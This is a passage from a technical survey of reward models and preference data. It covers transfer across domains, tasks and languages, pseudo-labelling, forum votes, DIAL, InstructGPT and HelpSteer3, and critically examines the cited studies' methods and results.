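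The clearest case of training that helped in one domain and hurt in another involved harmful requests. Before training, 36% of OLMo's replies about cybercrime and 48% of its replies about violence passed the filter. ORPO on cybercrime examples raised the cybercrime figure to about 47% but lowered the violence figure to about 42%, a drop that testing only on cybercrime would have missed. KTO on the same examples improved both, to 66–75% for cybercrime and 62–76% for violence, depending on whether SFT came first.

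### Pseudo-labels

Models that used no Reddit data scored highest on news. Karouzos and colleagues made preference pairs for each target domain by pseudo-labelling, in which a model produces the labels instead of people. A larger teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote three outputs for each input. The team paired each output with the original reference and labelled the teacher's text as preferred, without anyone comparing the two.

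SFT on the teacher's news summaries gave Llama a win rate of 83% on news, compared with 68.5% for the best DPO model trained on Reddit comparisons. OLMo reached 71%. A tenth of the data worked about as well as the full set, so a developer wouldn't need many teacher outputs.

The summaries became much more alike. For each of 500 articles, the team sampled 16 summaries and measured diversity as one minus their average similarity in meaning. Llama scored 0.46 after SFT on Reddit, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit and 0.07 after SFT or DPO on pseudo-labels. With GRPO on pseudo-labels, it scored 0.25 and still won 80% of comparisons on news, so most of the gain was possible without losing so much diversity.

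Similar summaries of one article aren't necessarily a problem, since a reader usually needs only one, and these contradicted each other less. Readers are more likely to notice when summaries of different articles sound the same. The DPO model trained on pseudo-labels began its summaries of pieces about food trends, a Greek island and football with "The article discusses", then reported what the author described or argued. Exact matching found this pattern in about 10% of its summaries, close to the teacher's 10.5%, but in only about 0.2% of both the references and the summaries from the model trained on Reddit.

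### A gain that is partly built in

In every pseudo-labelled pair, the preferred text is the teacher's and the rejected text is a reference. The evaluation counts how often a judge, GPT-5-nano, prefers the model's text to a reference. A model that learns to write like the teacher will therefore score well if the judge favours the teacher's style, whether or not readers would. Karouzos and colleagues had the same judge compare 200 of the teacher's news summaries with the references, and it preferred the teacher's 96.5% of the time. They present this as support for the labels, but the check is not independent because GPT-5-nano also produced the final win rates.

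Several of the results suggest that the models mainly learned to imitate the teacher:

- SFT on the teacher's summaries did as well as any method that also used the rejected references. Adding DPO lowered Llama's news win rate from 83% to 78.5%.
- The Llama model trained on the teacher's news summaries won 96% of comparisons on Reddit, more than the 90% for DPO on Reddit comparisons, although it had learned nothing from Reddit posts. The teacher's style seems to beat the references wherever the judge sees it.
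- The teacher's style may also be wordier. In the example about the Greek island, the pseudo-labelled DPO model wrote about 100 words, the reference had about 50 and the model trained on Reddit wrote 35. The judge's prompt asked for concise summaries, but the win rates are not adjusted for length.

The pseudo-labelled model's summaries may still be better than the references. The references are highlights that the 2020 labellers rated below an article's first three sentences, and a model with 70 billion parameters could easily write better summaries. This model and the best model trained on Reddit comparisons both beat the references, but only the pseudo-labelled model had been trained to prefer other text to them. The team could have checked how much of its lead is real by having the judge compare the two models' summaries directly.

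The judge also needs checking against people, which the team did only for forum answers. The team used five volunteers, without requiring expertise, and three of them judged each of 60 pairs about engineering and 60 about cooking. Excluding ties, each volunteer agreed with GPT-5-nano on between 62% and 80% of pairs. The volunteers agreed with each other on 69% of the engineering pairs and 77% of the cooking pairs.

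These rates look similar to those for the trained labellers of Reddit summaries, but after correction for chance, agreement between the volunteers was only 0.25 for engineering and 0.30 for cooking. People's choices in the cooking pairs were so one-sided that chance alone would have produced agreement on about two thirds of the pairs. For summaries, Karouzos and colleagues rely on earlier studies that compared GPT-4 with people, including one by Rafailov and colleagues that used only Reddit posts. Neither study had people check GPT-5-nano's choices between news summaries, where pseudo-labelling appeared to help most.

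## Reward models reused across tasks and languages

Karouzos and colleagues moved models between kinds of text but not between tasks. A reward model might also work for a new task, since accuracy and clarity matter in summaries, answers and translations. Developers could then train it mostly on existing human judgments and collect only a few for the new task. Votes on public forums are the largest source of such judgments.

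### From votes to pairs

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, built preference pairs from three public sources:

- StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 5.8 million pairs. The team gave each answer a score of $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded to a whole number, and added a point if the person who asked had accepted it. They then paired two answers to the same question that had different scores.
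- Reddit supplied 1.1 million. The two texts in a pair are comment threads that differ only in the last comment, and the one whose last comment has more upvotes counts as better.
- Wikipedia supplied 1.4 million. Each pair shows part of an article before and after an editor undid suspected vandalism, with the restored version as the better one.

Under the StackExchange rule, answers with 5 and 10 upvotes both score 3, so they can't form a pair unless the questioner accepted one of them. An accepted answer with 3 upvotes also scores 3.

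Vote counts depend on more than an answer's quality. Forum users vote on one answer at a time, often without reading the others, so nobody compares the two answers in a preference pair. An early answer has longer to collect votes, and a joke or a popular opinion can get more votes than a careful reply. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *WorldPM* that longer StackExchange answers tend to get slightly more votes, perhaps because their writers put in more effort. Most answers get fewer than ten votes, so a few people often decide which one counts as better.

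The vote margin between responses in the training pairs had little consistent effect on reward model performance. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on pairs one or two votes apart and another on pairs at least 11 votes apart. The wide-margin model scored 5 points higher on one benchmark, 4 points lower on another, and within about a point of the narrow-margin model on the remaining three.

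### Votes first, summaries second

Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models of up to 52 billion parameters on the votes, then fine-tuned them as reward models on each of seven smaller datasets. These were OpenAI's summary comparisons, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an event, and five sets of moral judgments.

With only 500 pairs for fine-tuning, the votes clearly raised average accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, but smaller models didn't seem to benefit. With 5,000 pairs the gain was smaller. The paper plots these gains without converting them into a number of labels saved, but the trend that Stiennon and colleagues reported allows a rough estimate. Each doubling of the summary data added about 1.1 percentage points, so a one-point gain from votes would be equivalent to nearly doubling the number of labels.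 That trend began at 8,000 comparisons. With only 500, a doubling should add more, so a one-point gain would be equivalent to a smaller increase in labels.

The benefit depended partly on an extra loss term that taught the model to imitate the better text in each pair. Without this term, training on votes usually made the reward model worse. Imitation alone made little difference, so the gain came from combining the two. Askell and colleagues suspect that votes alone taught the model shortcuts, such as judging by length.

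They also trained the model to score "good: A" above "bad: A", and "bad: B" above "good: B", instead of simply scoring answer A above answer B. On average, this gave 5 percentage points more accuracy than ordinary pairs after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, and 2 points more after 5,000. Their explanation is that ordinary pairs teach a detailed ranking, which the model then has to unlearn if the new task ranks things differently.

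A test of this explanation used 676 meaningless symbols in a random order. Reward models first learned a scrambled version of the order, made by swapping symbols at random, and then the true one. With 10 swaps, the early training saved a lot of data, but with 640, the model did worse than one trained from scratch. Preferences from one task can therefore slow learning on another if the two tasks rank outputs in conflicting ways. The good-or-bad version helped about as much as a moderately scrambled order.

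Some of the gain on summaries may come from shared subject matter. The Reddit vote data included forums for relationship advice and embarrassing stories, and OpenAI's summary data covers both subjects. Askell and colleagues left out a forum that overlapped with one of the moral tests but kept these two. The overlap can't be the whole explanation, because StackExchange and Wikipedia data also helped on average.

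They also tried replacing the less popular Reddit comment with one written by a language model. This helped somewhat more with summaries and much more with event continuations, both of which contain machine-written text, but gave no consistent advantage on the moral judgments, which contain none. As with the Fudan team's book translations, the reward model may have partly learned to recognise machine-written text.

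### One forum against another

Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba and Fudan University, also tested reward models trained only on votes, without fine-tuning them for the test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, and did the same with single sections of StackExchange.

| Test | Quora | Reddit | StackExchange | Its mathematics section | Its programming section | ArmoRM |
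|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 60.2% | 55.1% | 62.8% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Checkable answers | 57.7% | 59.4% | 62.1% | 62.0% | 63.0% | 64.3% |
| RMB | 66.1% | 59.5% | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 72.3% |
| RewardBench | 69.0% | 77.0% | 84.4% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 89.8% |
| RM-Bench | 60.9% | 60.7% | 72.5% | 75.0% | 74.9% | 75.4% |

Chatbot Arena is a site where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. The row for checkable answers averages five tests in which only one of two answers is correct. GPT-4 labelled most of RMB. The last two benchmarks mix chat, code, mathematics and safety. ArmoRM is an existing open reward model, included for comparison.

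The model trained only on mathematics did about as well as the one trained on the whole site, even at predicting which answers visitors to Chatbot Arena liked. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences don't depend on the subject. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that preferences carry over between subjects when the task is similar, because the training pairs and most of the test pairs are answers to someone's question or request.

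StackExchange sections also share a voting system and fairly strict moderation. Reddit and Quora cover subjects closer to everyday chat, yet they did worse than StackExchange on all five tests, so a community's voting seems to matter more than its subject matter. The language model may also have learned a good deal about answer quality before this training, in which case the votes mainly taught it to express that quality as a score.

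Length could also be part of the explanation. In a later, larger run, the reward model soon reached 82% accuracy on pairs where voters had favoured the longer answer, but only 57% where they had favoured the shorter one. Accuracy on the second group then rose slowly as the model saw more data. The models in the table learned from about a twentieth as many pairs, so they may still have relied heavily on length. Voters on a mathematics forum and visitors to a chatbot site could easily share a preference for longer answers.

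### Fifteen million pairs

For the larger run, Wang and colleagues used 15 million StackExchange pairs and models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. The results depended on the kind of test:

- On answers that looked good but contained planted errors or missed the point, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- On tests with a correct answer, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The 7-billion model improved on some tests and got worse on harder ones, and the smallest didn't improve on any.
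- On people's or GPT-4's preferences between answers, more data brought no clear improvement at any size.

Wang and colleagues suggest that style explains the missing trend. As training went on, their reward models relied less on length and formatting, while GPT-4 and visitors to Chatbot Arena kept favouring longer and more elaborate answers. When they corrected for style, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on Chatbot Arena.

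But style can't explain all of it. Trained people labelled HelpSteer2 using guidelines, and correcting for style barely changed its results, yet they also didn't improve with more data. Overconfidence is another possibility, because it can raise loss without changing accuracy. A reward model that is right on 65% of pairs has an average loss of 0.66 if every score gap is 1, and 0.83 if every gap is 2. But the style analysis removed this effect by rescaling the scores to suit each test, and extra votes still didn't help. Wang and colleagues call this an open question.

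Votes were more useful as a starting point for fine-tuning. The next table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's scores after fine-tuning on three preference datasets, with and without training on the votes first. The scores include the correction for style.

| Fine-tuning data | Chatbot Arena, without votes | With votes | Mathematics, without votes | With votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 64.8% | 66.7% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
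| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 65.1% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 68.1% | 68.9% | 79.4% | 83.0% |

On both tests, votes plus 7,000 labelled pairs did better than 100,000 labelled pairs alone. The datasets also differ in quality, so this comparison doesn't show exactly how many labels the votes save. On RMB's helpfulness questions, the 100,000 pairs alone did better. With 800,000 labelled pairs, the votes added little on Chatbot Arena, and on safety tests they didn't consistently help with any of the datasets.

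### A reward model from another language

Preference data are mostly in English, so developers also want to reuse them in other languages. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained six reward models, each on people's yes-or-no ratings of summaries in a different language. They used each reward model to improve summarisation in all six languages, both by reinforcement learning and by choosing the highest-scoring of several summaries. The underlying model, Google's mT5, had already learned from text in many languages.

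For English and Spanish, native or advanced speakers compared the results with summaries from the SFT model. The table shows the win rates.

| Language of the reward model | English summaries, best of n | English, reinforcement learning | Spanish summaries, best of n | Spanish, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.0% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| English | 60.9% | 61.4% | 67.4% | 65.9% |
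| Spanish | 62.6% | 58.7% | 69.0% | 62.7% |
| Russian | 51.9% | 61.9% | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| Turkish | 61.8% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 64.9% |
| Vietnamese | 52.3% | 66.2% | 61.2% | 64.7% |

Reward models from other languages clearly helped. Each reinforcement learning figure comes from about 250 summaries, with a standard error of roughly 3 points, and all of them are well above 50%. The best-of-n figures come from only 100 summaries each, with a standard error of about 5 points, so two of them could be due to chance.

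Wu and colleagues also report that a reward model trained on another language sometimes works better than one trained on the target language. The human ratings are too few to establish this. In a larger evaluation with a language model as the judge, the English reward model was better at picking the best of 64 summaries than the target language's own reward model in all five other languages. In Russian, for example, the win rate was 71% with the English reward model and 64% with the Russian one.

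Their explanation is that a reward model picks up quirks of its own language, such as giving higher scores to certain words, and a summariser in that language can exploit them. The evidence for this is thin, since simple word counts explained 65% of the variation in a reward model's scores on its own language, against 63% for a reward model from another language. Another possible reason is that the English reward model was trained on 14,000 ratings and the others on about 8,000 each. Across all six languages, the amount of data didn't predict which reward models worked best, but it may still have helped the English one.

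The Vietnamese result is harder to explain. On Vietnamese summaries, that reward model was about as accurate as always guessing the more common rating, yet using it for reinforcement learning gave the highest win rate in English. In general, accuracy on held-out ratings barely predicted how useful a reward model would be. An inaccurate reward model can still improve a summariser on average. It might also reward a simple feature that readers like, possibly length, which the win rates aren't adjusted for.

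A developer could instead translate the ratings and train a reward model in the new language. This worked slightly less well, with an average win rate of 57.5% compared with 58.8%, as judged by a language model. It also requires training a new reward model for every language. Wu and colleagues tested only languages with plenty of digital text, and they expect worse results where quality depends on culture.

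### Changing the language of the post or the summary

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model directly, without training a summariser. They used an open reward model trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons and machine-translated the test posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

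| Post | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration measures whether a reward model is as confident as it should be. If its scores imply a 73% chance that people chose a particular summary, it should be right on 73% of such pairs. LeVine and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten groups by confidence and computed

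$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\big|$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ pairs fall in group $m$. With translated summaries, accuracy fell by about 7 points and the calibration error rose to 20%, so the reward model gave little warning that its judgments had become less reliable. Part of the drop may come from the translations, since a mistake in translation can make the better summary worse.

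The team also tried to detect unfamiliar input from the scores alone, using $-\log(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1})$, where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the scores of the two summaries. This measure distinguished a fully translated pair from an original pair 77% of the time, but only 63% of the time when just the post was in another language. The measure has a weakness in principle because it depends on the overall level of the scores, which training on comparisons does not determine.

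### Summarising in Spanish is not translating

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the article and its summary were always in the same language. A reward model for translation has to compare texts in two languages. It also needs a different standard, because leaving out a minor detail often improves a summary but is an error in a translation.

LeVine and colleagues come closer to testing comparison across languages by pairing English posts with translated summaries. The reward model was no less accurate in this test than when both were translated. That could mean it compared meaning across languages well, or that it made little use of the post.

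Another of their tests supports the second explanation. They replaced, deleted or inserted random words in the posts, and even when the posts were completely random, accuracy fell less than they had expected. A reward model that largely ignores the post can still do fairly well, because confused or badly written summaries are easy to spot without it. Such a model would give high scores to fluent translations that differ in meaning from the source.

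### Making two domains look alike

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) describes DIAL, a method for developers who have labelled comparisons from the source domain but only unlabelled text from the target domain. For each input and output, a language model computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A small added layer turns the embedding into a reward. Training combines two losses.

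The source loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the labelled comparisons. The domain loss measures how far apart the embeddings of the two domains are. A second small network, the critic, gives each embedding $z$ a score $d(z)$ and learns to make the difference between the domains' average scores as large as possible:

$$W = \max_d \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[d(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[d(z)]\Big)$$

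A penalty limits how quickly $d$ can change from one embedding to the next, since otherwise the critic could make the difference arbitrarily large. Under that limit, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the source embeddings would have to move to match the target ones. The critic is trained to tell the domains apart, while the language model is trained to change its embeddings to make this harder. If the language model succeeds, the reward layer can't treat the two domains differently.

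Wu and Choudhury justify the method with an upper bound on the target error:

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \frac{K}{2}\,W$$

Here $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the average probabilities that the reward model gives to the worse output in the source and target domains, and $K$ is the fastest rate at which the reward can change with distance. The curve $\sigma$ has a slope of at most one quarter. Each pair contains two outputs, and moving either by a given distance changes its reward by at most $K$ times that distance, so the error can grow by at most $2 \times K \times \frac{1}{4} = K/2$ times the distance. With a source error of 0.30, a distance of 0.2 and $K = 1$, the target error is at most 0.40.

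The bound assumes that a single true reward function determines which output is better in both domains. This is plausible when the same forum answers appear in English and Korean, but doubtful for summaries and translations, because a summary should leave out details that a translation should keep. Bringing the embeddings of the two domains closer together doesn't help if the criteria for a better output differ between the tasks.

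Wu and Choudhury describe a similar failure in an odd-one-out puzzle. Suppose each source list contains several fruits and one vegetable, and each target list contains several vegetables and one fruit. The model could align the two domains by matching fruits with vegetables and learn to pick the item that is "not a fruit", which is wrong for every target list. In the experiments, DIAL avoided many such errors. It raised average accuracy across 20 pairs of food categories from 32% to 56%, compared with 20% for guessing.

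### What DIAL gained

They tested the method on four kinds of transfer with a 2-billion-parameter model. Two of the tests used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which consists of pairs of Reddit answers with users' votes as the preferences. The questions came from forums about legal advice, science and simple explanations.

| From labelled source to unlabelled target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
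|---|---|---|---|
| English forum answers to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal rewrites of forum answers to the originals | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten safety comparisons to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Fragments of student arguments to whole essays (correlation with human scores) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

Across languages, DIAL matched training on labels in the target language. But the conditions were favourable because the target texts were machine translations of the same Reddit data. Even with target-language labels, accuracy was only 66%, which shows how hard forum votes are to predict.

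Of the four tests, the essay test comes closest to a change of task. The source data were scored fragments of 10 to 100 words, such as a thesis or a rebuttal, and the target was essays of about 200 to 600 words. DIAL's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the human scores, so they accounted for about a third of the variation in them. With target labels, the share was nearly three quarters. The quality of an essay also depends on how its parts fit together, and a reward model trained only on fragments has no examples of this.

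The domain loss also contributed little on the essays. Two simpler methods reached a correlation of 0.57 by adding a text-prediction loss to the source training. Both scored very slightly higher than DIAL on how well they ranked the essays.

Wu and Choudhury also used the method during reinforcement learning, treating the policy's latest outputs as the target domain. In a small test of when to answer and when to refuse, the policy learned faster and did better on new prompts than one trained with a fixed reward model. This use of the method addresses the problem Stiennon and colleagues found when policies moved away from the outputs their reward model was trained on.

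Jia (2024), in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, trains one reward model on several domains so that it can be used in new ones. In each round, a policy is trained on example outputs from one domain, with more weight on those that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is then adjusted in the direction that would have made the policy better match people's preferences. A new domain requires example outputs but no preference comparisons. Jia reports better results than the competing methods on 18 sets of questions that were not used to train the reward model.

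### From summaries to answers or translations

The most direct test of transfer between tasks would be to train a reward model only on comparisons of summaries and measure how often it agrees with labellers on answers or translations. Askell and colleagues instead studied transfer from forum votes to summaries, and they fine-tuned on summaries before testing. Wang and colleagues also started from votes, but they don't report separate scores for summaries or translations. Wu and Choudhury leave transfer between very different tasks to future work.

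Such a test would need no new labels, because WebGPT's comparisons of answers are public and Xu, Sharaf and colleagues' translation data include about 1,600 pairs in which people preferred one translation. With that many pairs, the standard error would be about 1.2 percentage points. The result would need to be compared with a rule that always picks the longer text, and with a reward model trained on the same number of comparisons from the new task.

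Testing a summarisation reward model on answers would require a substitute for the post, since a question doesn't contain the facts needed to answer it. Supplying WebGPT's quotations with the question would make question answering more like summarisation. Running the test with and without the quotations would show whether the model's scores depend on how well the evidence supports an answer or mostly on how clearly the answer is written.

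## One dataset for many tasks: InstructGPT and HelpSteer3

Developers can avoid relying on transfer between tasks by collecting comparisons on whatever people ask a model to do. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took most of their prompts from requests that customers submitted while trying out an earlier version of InstructGPT. Labellers wrote the rest, mainly because customers had rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions before that version existed.

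Almost half of the customers' prompts were requests for new text, such as a story or an advertisement. Questions made up 15%, most of them without a supplied text to answer from, and requests for summaries made up 4.2%. Translation had no separate category, but the paper lists one translation request as an example of rewriting. Rewriting made up 6.6% of the prompts. More than 96% of the data was in English.

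The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, 26,584 of them from customers. About 1,100 of the customers' prompts (4.2%) asked for a summary. Labellers ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The set therefore probably contained 7,000 to 40,000 comparisons of summaries, including ties. The 2020 summary project had trained on 64,832 comparisons.

Ranking several outputs produces many pairs for the time spent reading, but the pairs overlap. Nine outputs give 36 pairs, yet they can be ordered in only about 363,000 ways, so a full ranking holds no more information than 18 or 19 independent two-way choices. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on each output up to eight times in one pass through the data and overfitted, meaning that it learned the training examples too closely to judge new ones well. Processing all the pairs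 from one prompt in a single step prevented this and was much faster.

### Forty labellers

About 40 people hired through Upwork and Scale AI produced the data. Some prompts touched on sensitive subjects, so the researchers selected people partly for their ability to recognise offensive or upsetting content. During screening, candidates flagged such content, ranked outputs and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. The rough cut-off was 75% agreement with the researchers on the flags and rankings. Candidates also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

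Labellers were generally told to skip tasks they lacked the expertise to judge. Using one team for every task therefore leaves the dataset with few judgments on specialised requests.

The labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (margin of error 1.5 points), close to the rates for Reddit summaries and WebGPT's answers. A second group, hired from the same companies without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening therefore didn't produce unusually high agreement, though the two groups may have judged different outputs.

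To test how much the reward model's accuracy depended on who had labelled its training data, the team divided the labellers into five groups and trained on four at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% on new comparisons by the labellers used for training and 69.6% on comparisons by the group left out. The drop is small, but all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions.

Those instructions changed between training and evaluation. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and avoiding harm first, the priorities Ouyang and colleagues say they really care about. The researchers left the harder problem of teaching the model when to refuse for later work.

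Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. When summarising or answering questions about a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Preferences collected across many tasks therefore improved accuracy on tasks that were only a small part of the data.

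### Losses on questions and translation

InstructGPT was trained with SFT on labellers' demonstrations, then with reinforcement learning using the reward model. Without a further change to the second stage, this training made the model worse at several standard tests. The table shows scores for models with 175 billion parameters. The first three tests consist of questions about a passage, scored by word overlap with the correct answer (F1, from 0 to 100), and the last is a translation test scored with BLEU.

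| Test | Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | After both stages | After both stages, with pre-training updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (often needs arithmetic) | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | No | 42.6 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| QuAC | Yes | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
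| French to English | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column shows the effect of mixing in pre-training updates, in which the model goes back to predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

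The first part is the usual reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the second, $z$ is a piece of pre-training text, and $\gamma$, set to 27.8, controls how much weight is given to predicting that text well. The team used eight times as many pieces of pre-training text as reinforcement learning examples.

The updates recovered 69% to 76% of the loss on translation, and all of the loss on SQuADv2 when the prompt contained examples. On DROP without examples, they recovered only 15%. An SFT model without reinforcement learning scored 15.8 on that version of DROP, so preference training may have caused little of the loss. On translation without examples, the SFT model scored 36.9, only two points below GPT-3, which suggests that most of the loss there came from the reinforcement learning stage. These comparisons are approximate because the reinforcement learning started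 from a separately trained SFT model.

Strengthening the KL penalty did not fix the problem. In a test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the penalty measuring divergence from GPT-3, even 100 times the normal strength did not restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty covers only the policy's answers to customers' prompts. Few of those prompts involve translation, so the penalty barely limits how the model's translations change, even though the same parameters produce them. Pre-training text covers a much wider range of material, so training on it preserves more of the model's original behaviour.

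The updates also provide only partial protection. When the team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's but ended slightly below them.

Some of the losses may reflect a change in style. One DROP question asks which age group in a city was the second largest, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". A model that replies "The second largest age group was 25 to 44" is correct, but only three of its nine words match. By simple word overlap, its score is

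$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 3}{9 + 3} = 0.5$$

Labellers may well prefer the full sentence. Examples in the prompt show the model the expected answer format, and adding them cut the loss on DROP from 14.5 points to 7.5. On translation, examples only cut the loss from 14.8 to 13.4, so an unfamiliar format is less likely to explain the loss there. BLEU may still exaggerate the loss, and nobody asked translators to compare the outputs.

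Training on standard tasks has the opposite weakness. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two collections of public language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

InstructGPT also followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although both were rare in its training data. For example, it wrote a story about a frog in French when asked in French, but it often replied in English to requests in other languages. These results are a sign of policy transfer, but the paper gives only selected examples and no success rate. A developer would have to test a policy trained on general preferences on a particular task to know whether it has kept its earlier skills there or gained new ones.

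### Four groups of labellers

For its later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA hired different people for each kind of specialised request. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected judgments on 40,476 pairs of answers from 17 language models. The prompts came from two public collections of chatbot conversations.

| Category | Pairs | Requirement for labellers | Agreement (weighted kappa) |
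|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Standard | 0.896 |
| STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Multilingual (13 languages) | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI managed the first three groups, and the translation company Translated managed the fourth. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale with no option for a tie, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could look up facts online but could not use a language model.

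The general rules put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Labellers had to weigh errors by importance instead of counting them. If the question is who won the 2024 European football championship, an answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that names England and gets both right.

Some categories had rules of their own. Labellers of code also considered whether it had enough comments and followed an accepted style, and those judging other languages penalised answers in the wrong one. Even under shared rules, people gave different reasons. Words related to correctness appeared in 62% of the explanations for STEM, 55% for code and 49% for general requests. (The multilingual figure was 42%, but those explanations were much shorter.)

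The team removed any pair for which at least one labeller had called both answers invalid. It then kept the three most similar judgments on each remaining pair, the same filter used for HelpSteer2-Preference. The high agreement in the table was measured after this filtering.

The lower figure for other languages probably doesn't mean that those labellers disagreed more. Weighted kappa works like Krippendorff's alpha, and here it counts each disagreement as the square of the distance between two labels, so the disagreement expected by chance is about twice the variance of the labels. We can estimate the observed disagreement from the published standard deviations of the final preferences, 2.04 for general requests and 1.70 for other languages:

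$$(1-0.896) \times 2 \times 2.04^2 \approx 0.87 \qquad (1-0.857) \times 2 \times 1.70^2 \approx 0.83$$

The two groups therefore disagreed by about the same amount. The multilingual labellers made milder judgments, which lowered the disagreement expected by chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies may have trained people differently, or that the prompts in other languages may have been easier.

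The dataset also leaves out much of what people ask chatbots. Labellers skipped requests for medical, legal or financial advice, requests that needed information from after July 2024, and anything that called for more than 2,000 words. Code requests in languages other than English are missing too, because neither of the two relevant groups of labellers covered them.

Dividing the work this way still requires task-specific collection. The four categories share a rating scale and most of their instructions, but NVIDIA had to find separate labellers for each category and add instructions for two. Lambert reports that developers have to book mathematics and coding labellers weeks in advance because demand is so high. The main saving comes from sharing the design, software and quality checks. By contrast, InstructGPT's single team was easier to organise but had to skip requests beyond its expertise.

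The size of the workforce also affects how a project can control quality. InstructGPT's 40 labellers ranked outputs for an average of about 800 training prompts each, so the researchers could answer questions and discuss difficult cases with them. HelpSteer3's labellers each contributed only about 19 of the retained judgments, so the team had to rely more on entry requirements and filtering.

### Does pooling the categories help?

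Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on different parts of the data and tested them on two benchmarks. RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, and JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one.

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| General | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| STEM | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% |
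| General, STEM and code | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| All four | 78.5% | 68.9% |

Training on all three English categories together gave a better reward model than training on any one of them alone. Adding the multilingual data lowered both scores, leaving the model no better than one trained on the 4,918 STEM pairs alone. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so the smaller differences may be noise.

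The multilingual reward model did best on RM-Bench because answer length influenced it less. When both answers were short, it and the English reward model (trained on the other three categories) each picked the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 60% and the multilingual model's only to 78%. The two groups of labellers had in effect trained the models to weigh length differently, and pooling their judgments averaged the two weightings.

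Specialist labels didn't necessarily help on the matching test either. The reward model trained only on code scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, while the one trained only on STEM scored 66.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the test measures only whether the code is correct, while their labellers also valued comments and style. A developer who wants readable code might still prefer the code-trained model.

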